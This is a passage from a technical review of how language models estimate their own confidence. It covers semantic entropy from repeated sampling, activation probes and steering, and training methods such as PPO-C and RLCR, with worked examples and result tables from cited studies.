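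Model size helps less consistently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models within a generation are better calibrated, and Flash-Lite's poor result fits that. But the smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano scored 0.131 and 0.133, better than the full GPT-5 at low effort. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the larger Llama model was less biased towards its own answers than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3 model was more biased.

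More reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5 improved from low to standard effort by more than its run-to-run variation, but did not improve further at high effort. Reasoning models did far better on LifeEval but no better on the long software repairs. A likely explanation is that extra reasoning helps when the model can check an answer, or calculate its chance of being right, from the information it has, but whether a software repair works often depends on details the model never examined.

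Newer models may also respond better to careful prompts. Hsiao tested models as judges of other texts, such as summaries, after warning them that they had been overconfident in the past and telling them to argue both sides before deciding. This prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% on a test of factual accuracy. Older models became less accurate under the same prompt, while newer ones mostly did not. On the recent GPT models, stated confidence was also more reliable than a score based on token probabilities when the criterion was more subjective. That comparison covered only four GPT models. Judging other texts also avoids the problem of a model's confidence in its own answers.

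Task difficulty explains more of the disagreement between studies than size or effort does. On the multiple-choice questions of *Confidence Bench*, the best models' stated confidence was within about 7 to 9 percentage points of their accuracy on average. Models released within months of those overstated their chances by 34 to 55 points on software repairs that succeeded 22% to 35% of the time. A later model overstated its chances by 51 points on the open conjectures. Stated confidence has therefore become more useful on questions that recent models usually get right, but it remains least reliable on tasks they usually fail, where users most need the warning.

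## Confidence from agreement among repeated answers

A user who distrusts a model's stated confidence can ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Sample agreement expresses the result of that check as a number. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with almost any model, but it takes several times as much computation as a single answer and can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

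### From ten answers to one number

Suppose a program asks a model for the usual adult dose of a medicine ten times, each time in a new conversation and with random sampling. The wording varies, but six answers give 500 mg, three give 250 mg and one gives 50 mg. The program groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share, 60%, as its confidence in 500 mg. Researchers call choosing the most common answer "self-consistency". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* lists Wang and colleagues (2023) among those who used that answer's share of the samples as a confidence score.

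Each share applies only to the answer it was calculated for, so a user who received one of the 250 mg answers should see a confidence of 30%, not 60%.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

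Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is one wording of an answer, and $c$ is a group of wordings with the same meaning. If token probabilities are unavailable, each group's share of the samples can stand in for $p(c \mid x)$. For the dose question, this gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. If the other four answers had all differed, the largest group would still hold 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

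Unlike the share of answers that agree, semantic entropy is not a probability, so a value of 0.90 nats cannot be compared with an accuracy of 60%. It can only rank questions from less to more doubtful, which is why studies of it usually report AUROC. It also applies to the whole question rather than to a particular answer, so it is the same for a user who got 500 mg and one who got 50 mg.

Grouping answers by meaning matters because differences in wording alone can make a model seem uncertain. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers, and 0.33 if the first two count as one.

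The original method estimated the entropy by averaging $-\ln p$ over the groups with equal weight. This gives 1.34 instead of 0.90 for the shares in the dose example, because the single 50 mg answer counts as much as the six for 500 mg. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, weighted each group by its probability, as in the formula above. They also introduced the version that uses only counts, and found that it worked about as well.

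### How a second model groups the answers

A program needs a way to tell that "500 mg" and "Take half a gram" mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each entailed the other, meaning that if either one was true, the other had to be true as well.

The researchers gave this job to DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It received the question along with each answer, because an answer like "Paris" isn't a full statement by itself. The program compared each new answer with only one member of each existing group, since any answer that matches one member should match them all. The researchers checked 300 results by hand and found that the model's judgments were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues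 instead asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer entailed the other.

Grouping errors can change the result a good deal. "500 mg with food" entails "500 mg", but not the reverse. If two of the six matching answers mention food, a strict comparison splits the group into four and two. Confidence drops from 60% to 40%, and entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain about when a television service launched.

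The opposite mistake, grouping answers that differ in meaning, is more dangerous in medicine. If the second model puts 500 mg and 250 mg in the same group, confidence rises to 90% and entropy falls to 0.33, even though one dose is twice the other.

### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested four base models from the OPT family, with 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and about 8,000 questions about a supplied passage (CoQA). With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for the largest model. It did better than P(True), ordinary entropy and a measure of word overlap between the answers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to P(True), because the models were smaller than in the original P(True) work and computing limits meant the prompt had ten solved examples instead of twenty.

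Much of the information came from counting the groups. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.9 different answers to questions it got right and 3.9 to questions it got wrong. The number of groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the work to six chat models and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and maths word problems. For each question, they sampled ten answers to measure entropy and generated one more with very little randomness, which GPT-4 compared with the reference answer. Some datasets came with passages, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages.

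| Method | Average AUROC over 30 pairs of model and dataset |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. That consistency is more impressive than the average score, because the method needs no graded answers, whereas the trained classifier got worse on kinds of question it hadn't seen. Still, an AUROC of 0.79 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the method rates the wrong one as more reliable about one time in five.

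### Answers that are wrong every time

If all ten answers give the same wrong dose, the confidence is 100% and the semantic entropy is 0, which are the best possible scores. Asking more times wouldn't change them if the model kept giving the same dose.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct mutant protein, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Resampling will expose this confabulation, but it will miss a common misconception learned from the training text, because the model will repeat it. This fits Tian and colleagues' GPT-4 results, where agreement among samples was far worse calibrated on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA than on trivia.

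Post-training can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which increases the share of questions where all sampled answers agree and agreement cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Semantic entropy is 0 for every one of those questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5, because ties count half.

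The 40% figure depends on the grouping method. Liu grouped answers by the two-word phrases they shared, which can put paraphrases in different groups. A method that compares numerical representations of the texts gave 79%, but it can group similar answers that differ in one important detail. The true share may lie between the two.

The loss of variety also differs greatly between models. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten matching answers to 1% of questions, and the post-trained version did so on 28.5%. The figure was 5.5% for the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 1% for Mistral 7B. In one series of models, it rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after fine-tuning on examples and 4% after DPO. The claim that post-training generally makes sampling ineffective is therefore too strong. These results also come from a single-author preprint that used questions poorly suited to the method. A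 developer can measure the problem in a particular model without grading answers, by counting how often all the samples agree.

Sampling more randomly helps only a little. When the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, was raised from 0.3 to 1.5, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 62% to 38%.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token probabilities could in principle catch some consistent errors, because a model may give the same answer every time while assigning its tokens fairly low probabilities. Liu found some support for this on questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group, where the average entropy of the token distributions had an AUROC of 0.603. That is better than chance, but the AUROC was only 0.52 on TruthfulQA as a whole. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes another remedy,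 grouping sampled answers in the same way but scoring the groups with the model's raw logits instead of normalised probabilities.

### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

A high AUROC doesn't show that 60% agreement means 60% accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper by Apple researchers, tests whether agreement matches accuracy by drawing 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and comparing the share of the most common answer with how often that answer is right. Its more than 650 experiments cover trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

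Base models were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, even for models with under a billion parameters. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers to those questions also vary more.

This is surprising, because pre-training rewards the model for predicting tokens and never groups answers by meaning. The proposed explanation resembles the argument by Kalai and colleagues that an overconfident model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, over many questions, and is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that meaning by 6/7, and scaling up everything else to match, would move the 70% to 60%. The part of the log loss that depends on the choice of meaning would fall from

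$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

to 0.673. Pre-training should already have found such an easy improvement.

However, a model writes one token at a time, so to make this adjustment from the first token it needs an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to end up with each meaning. That is feasible for "What is the capital of France?" but much harder for a maths problem that takes ten steps to solve. The theory therefore predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model.

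The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it has no adjustment of this kind left to make. They also prove that the adjustment is simple to compute if the model can predict its own answers. For the remaining step, they assume, plausibly, that training finds all the easily learned improvements.

They tested the condition on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family, each answering in three styles. For each combination of model and style, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed, which happened mostly with step-by-step reasoning.

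Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, agreement is only 60%, but the most common answer is right. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always correct even when agreement was modest.

The argument fails for a different reason after preference training, which replaces the log loss that would have moved the 70% to 60%. Post-trained models were often overconfident, but when they reasoned step by step they were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on a harder set. A developer who raised the confidence scores to suit the easier problems would worsen the overconfidence on the harder ones.

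The researchers expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA because its questions are about misconceptions that people often repeat. Good calibration on trivia is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a medical question that much of the internet gets wrong.

### Comparisons with cheaper methods

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and grouping them takes more. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares semantic entropy with perplexity, which is the inverse of the length-normalised token probability and needs only one answer. The table gives average AUROCs over three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o mini judging whether answers were correct.

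| Model and prompt | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.760 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.712 | 0.570 |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | 0.732 | 0.645 |

Sampling was clearly worth the cost for Mistral. For Llama it gained 0.035 without examples in the prompt and lost slightly with them.

The paper mainly criticizes how earlier studies decided which answers were correct. Many used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and can give a correct answer a low score because it is long. On one dataset, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral was 0.852 with ROUGE and 0.584 with the GPT judge. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure, but the drop is 31% relative to the higher one. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

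Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE, so this objection applies to their results, although they found much the same with other word-matching measures. It has less force against the main results of Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge and checked its judgments against people's. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple measures based on answer length rival or beat semantic entropy, so it makes sense to check that ten samples do better than answer length before paying for them.

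Asking the model whether its answer is correct may also have caught up with semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that this method, P(True), improved with model size and suggested it might become more competitive. Xie and colleagues later used a yes-or-no question that had an AUROC of 0.829 on trivia with Qwen3-4B. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy reached 0.832 on trivia with Llama 3.1 8B. The models and graders were different, so these results don't establish a tie, but the yes-or-no method needed only one answer and one extra token.

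Some evidence in favour of sampling is weaker than it looks. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, which implies near certainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). These results are hard to reconcile, because a letter with a probability close to 100% should appear in nearly every sample drawn under the same conditions. The two measurements may differ because they used different sampling settings, rather than because sampling detected doubt that token entropy missed.

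Another way to reduce the computation is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal state in a single pass.

### How many samples, and how random

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model would give a particular answer. If it would give that answer 60% of the time, the number of matching answers in ten has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so anything from four to eight is unremarkable. With 50 samples, the standard deviation of the share of matching answers falls from 15 percentage points to 7. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the model would always give the same answer, since an answer it gives 90% of the time will appear in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

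Taking the largest group also biases the estimate upward. If a model chooses between two doses with equal probability, the larger group will hold 62% of ten samples on average, because the samples usually split unevenly by chance. With 50 samples, the average is still 56%. A small sample therefore makes a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident on the questions it is least sure about.

Temperature also changes the confidence. Software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax. Suppose the three doses are single tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The model's confidence in 500 mg rises by 18 percentage points even though the model itself hasn't changed.

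Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which balanced the variety of the answers against their accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found that the sampling details mattered little. Both results concern ranking, and a change of temperature can make calibration much worse without affecting ranking. The argument about base models applies to the distribution the model learned, which is the one sampled at a temperature of 1.

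### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Two biographies of the same person almost never have exactly the same meaning, so agreement between whole answers is a poor measure of confidence in long texts. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't work well either, because the model may write about the person's family the first time and their career the next.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Their method then took five steps:

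1. A model split each biography into single factual claims, 150 in total.
2. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer.
3. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program computed the semantic entropy of those three answers and the original claim.
5. It averaged the entropy over the six questions to get one score for the claim.

They loosened the grouping rule for this test, so that two answers matched if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. If more than half the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", they set the entropy to its maximum.

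The researchers judged 45 of the 150 claims to be false. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True). P(True) was slightly more accurate once the researchers discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims. The test used only a few biographies, about people chosen for their obscurity, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on medical advice.

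A patient needs a score for each claim when a reply contains four true statements and one wrong dose. But scoring each claim takes a lot of computation. The method generates eighteen new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in this test, which was only a short paragraph long. The researchers found that most of the method's errors came from the step of writing questions, since a question can miss the main point of the claim.

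The entropy also can't show which answer differs from the others. Suppose the reply gives a dose of 500 mg. If two of the three new answers also give 500 mg and one gives 250 mg, the entropy of the four answers is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if all three new answers give 250 mg, even though they all contradict the original claim. A developer could tell these cases apart by counting how many new answers agree with the claim.

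## Reading and training confidence inside the model

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of computation, and signs of a model's uncertainty may already appear in a single pass. While a model processes a question, it computes thousands of numbers that users never see, and researchers can check whether those numbers differ between the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately.

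### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes these as input. A small classifier called a probe can use the activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

To build one, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the activations at one layer and one token for each question, and marks the model's answers right or wrong. The usual classifier is logistic regression, as in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026). It learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability:

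$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.85, the probability is 70%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the predicted probability rises as the activations move along it. The language model itself doesn't change.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method. They averaged a model's activations separately for questions it had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong, then scored each new question by its position along the line between the two averages. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability, so a developer would need another step to turn it into a percentage.

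They read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a similar predictor for Anthropic's models and called its output P(IK), for "I know", meaning the probability that the model knows the answer. P(True), by contrast, applies to an answer the model has already given.

### What probes achieve

A probe can detect errors that a model's stated confidence doesn't reveal. When Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia, the model's stated confidence predicted errors barely better than chance, but probes had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token they used. The best probe used a middle layer at the last token of the answer.

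Probes can also predict whether an answer will be correct before the model starts writing it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. A classifier using only prompt length scored 0.66.

Comparing a probe with simple measures, such as question length, matters because some questions are easy to recognise as hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe usually beat such measures. One exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B's single answers to maths problems, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and question length alone had 0.73.

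Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems at three levels of reasoning effort and took the most common of five answers each time.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC of linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 |

A likely explanation is that the model now does more of its computation after the point where the probe reads the activations. A small neural network did better than the linear probe at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.76, so some of the information was still there but harder for a linear probe to read. But the network was much worse than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts.

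Even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose which of several models should answer each question. On one maths benchmark, this method matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

### How probes fail on new subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on trivia questions and tested them on other kinds of question, using six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. On birth years, their AUROC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than that of the best alternative, which was either the model's stated confidence or a classifier that saw only the text of the question. The classifier had done slightly better than the probes on trivia, probably by using patterns specific to trivia questions.

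No method predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The difficulty seems to come from problems that take several steps rather than from arithmetic, since the same trivia probes beat the alternatives by 28 to 39 points on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". The paper instead suggests that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently.

Calibration can also fail on new subjects. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe had an ECE of 0.10 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.38 on six other datasets. Its AUROC was low in both cases, at 0.55 and 0.53 respectively. This probe read the model's final layer, while the best layers in the other studies were usually in the middle or somewhat later.

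A hospital would therefore need graded medical questions to train and check a probe, though perhaps not many. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results on trivia with as few as 160 examples.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why stated confidence reflects so little of the information that probes can find. They trained two kinds of probe on three open-weight models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

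They then compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions typically have a similarity about 0.02 above or below zero, so the probes were barely more aligned than chance.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need but don't use it when generating a confidence score. The angle between the probes can't establish this alone, because perpendicular probes can still make identical predictions. For example, if two activations are always equal, a probe that reads only the first can make the same predictions as one that reads only the second, even though their weights have a cosine of 0. The stronger evidence is that the models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated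 on maths problems even though a probe could predict their accuracy fairly well.

The result also depends on the prompt and on how the researchers calculate the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine reached +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for confidence and fell as low as −0.63 for one that also asked for a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to solve the problem seems to have been enough to change the relationship.

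They next tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. To find a direction for stated confidence, they asked the same questions with eleven prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, and subtracted the average activations for low-confidence replies from those for high-confidence ones. On maths problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong steering towards low confidence and 99% with equally strong steering towards high confidence.

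To improve calibration, they used the accuracy probe's prediction for each question as the target confidence and chose the amount of steering that usually produced it. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on maths problems.

| Model | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

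The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the figures work out to about 3.4- to 10.6-fold. The figures compare the model's average confidence across 50 replies with its accuracy over 50 attempts, so they do not show the confidence a user would see with one answer.

The probe estimates whether an answer is right, and steering makes the model write that estimate without adding any information to it. A developer with access to the activations could show users the probe's estimate directly, but the published comparison does not include that option.

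### When the model computes its stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on Gemma 3 27B, mainly with trivia questions. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.

In the prompts, the model's answer came first, then a newline, then the request for a confidence rating. A language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so its activations at the newline can't depend on the request. If those activations contain a confidence estimate, the model formed it without being asked.

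Steering at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence, while steering at the next token had no effect. The researchers also replaced the newline's activations in a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

The researchers then blocked the flow of information between tokens. Blocking information from the question and answer to the last token of the prompt changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking information from the newline to that token changed it in about 21%. This only partly supports the idea that the model retrieves a stored estimate, since most ratings did not change. The effect appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information may have reached the last token through the many tokens in between.

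Kumaran and colleagues found similar results with Qwen 2.5 7B and with Magistral Small, a reasoning model. They also asked whether stated confidence merely repeats the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the newline explained 38%.

They take this as a sign of sophisticated self-evaluation. It does show that stated confidence depends on more than token probabilities, but the other influences may have nothing to do with correctness. They did not make Gemma's stated confidence better at identifying errors than the length-normalised token probability of its answers, which had an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

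### Whether the model knows it is wrong

Probe results show that a model's activations contain information that predicts errors, but not that the model recognises a particular answer as wrong. The researcher labels the wrong answers, and the probe learns which activations tend to accompany them.

Much of this information is available before the model answers, when there is no mistake to detect. It may be closer to a measure of how familiar the topic is. That would still be useful on obscure questions, but it could fail to flag a medical myth that appeared often in the training data and that the model repeats with high confidence.

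A model may not use the information that a probe can find. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from activations at tokens where steering had no effect on stated confidence. Both steering studies intervened on the direction associated with stated confidence, so neither tested whether strengthening the signal for accuracy would change the model's behavior. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some evidence that the signal and behavior are linked, since models tended to volunteer "I don't know" on questions with low probe scores. But this correlation could arise if both the reply and the score depend on how obscure the question is.

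### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Developers can try to correct stated confidence during training, starting with the reward that makes it inaccurate. If the reward model used in RLHF favours confident statements, the assistant will learn to make them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias by taking pairs of replies, one better than the other, and adding a random confidence rating to each reply, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3).

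A reward model called ArmoRM scored the better reply higher in 92% of pairs when the replies had no confidence ratings. That fell to 41% when the better reply had a low rating and the worse one a high rating. When two copies of the same reply differed only in the rating, ArmoRM scored the more confident copy higher 97% of the time for good replies and 87% of the time for bad ones. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, a model trained with DPO that can also score replies. It scored the more confident copy higher in about 60% of cases for both good and bad replies.

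Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of replies with high and low ratings, so that it learns to prefer high confidence in good replies and low confidence in bad ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from the reply, gets a reward $\hat{r}$ for what remains, and adjusts it:

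$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a reply gains 0.48 if it scores 0.6 above the average and loses 0.48 if it scores 0.6 below.

Both methods work without an answer key, which makes them suitable for open-ended conversation. But PPO-C doesn't use a proper scoring rule. Suppose a reply has a 70% chance of scoring 0.6 above the average and a 30% chance of scoring 0.6 below it. If the model states confidence $s$, the expected adjustment is $0.48(s - 0.5)$. This is largest at $s = 1$, so the model would do best to state 100% confidence instead of 70%.

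The table compares the methods on Llama3-8B when it reasoned step by step.

| Test | ECE: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | AUROC: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.257 | 0.191 | 0.155 | 0.523 | 0.550 | 0.558 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.117 | 0.629 | 0.579 | 0.605 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.329 | 0.585 | 0.567 | 0.519 |
| Professional subjects (MMLU) | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.380 | 0.561 | 0.542 | 0.597 |

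Calibration improved in seven of the eight comparisons with ordinary PPO. AUROC fell in five of the eight, although Leng and colleagues say it consistently improved. The changes mostly lowered the model's confidence without helping it separate right answers from wrong ones, and the errors on professional subjects remained very large. However, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 73.9% to 77.0% with PPO-M and 76.4% with PPO-C, and scores on a test of conversation hardly changed.

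A version of PPO-M for DPO improved discrimination more. On GSM8K, it cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.60, so part of the gain came from the data.

### A reward for accurate confidence

When an answer key is available, the reward can compare stated confidence directly with the outcome. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

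$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

An answer that has a probability $p$ of being correct then earns, on average,

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being right. If that probability is 70%, the model receives an average reward of 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated.

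The best possible average reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so the model still gains by giving its best answer. If the reward were only the negative squared error, a model could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an honest 70% would earn −0.21 on average.

Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score would create a similar problem, even with the point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly reported confidence would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberate error with 0% confidence would again earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with proper scoring rules whose penalties are suitably bounded, which excludes the logarithmic score.

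Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from two passages. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those passages so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

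| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

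RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination on the other datasets, which is harder than lowering every confidence by a similar amount. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large, so a user could not take the stated percentage literally on a new subject.

Training on maths gave weaker results. ECE was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 when the reward covered only correctness. Showing the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty beforehand lowered ECE to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

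Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the model trained only for correctness to do this lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, with an objective based on the Brier score.

Researchers tested RLCR and the changes to PPO on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the same training would help a much larger assistant.

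### Training a small model on its own success rate

A developer can also fine-tune a model on examples that show which confidence to state for each question. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B after pre-registering the study, which means filing the method and the rules for judging it before collecting the data. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence was 5% if none of the ten answers was correct, 95% if all ten were, and between those values for the rest.

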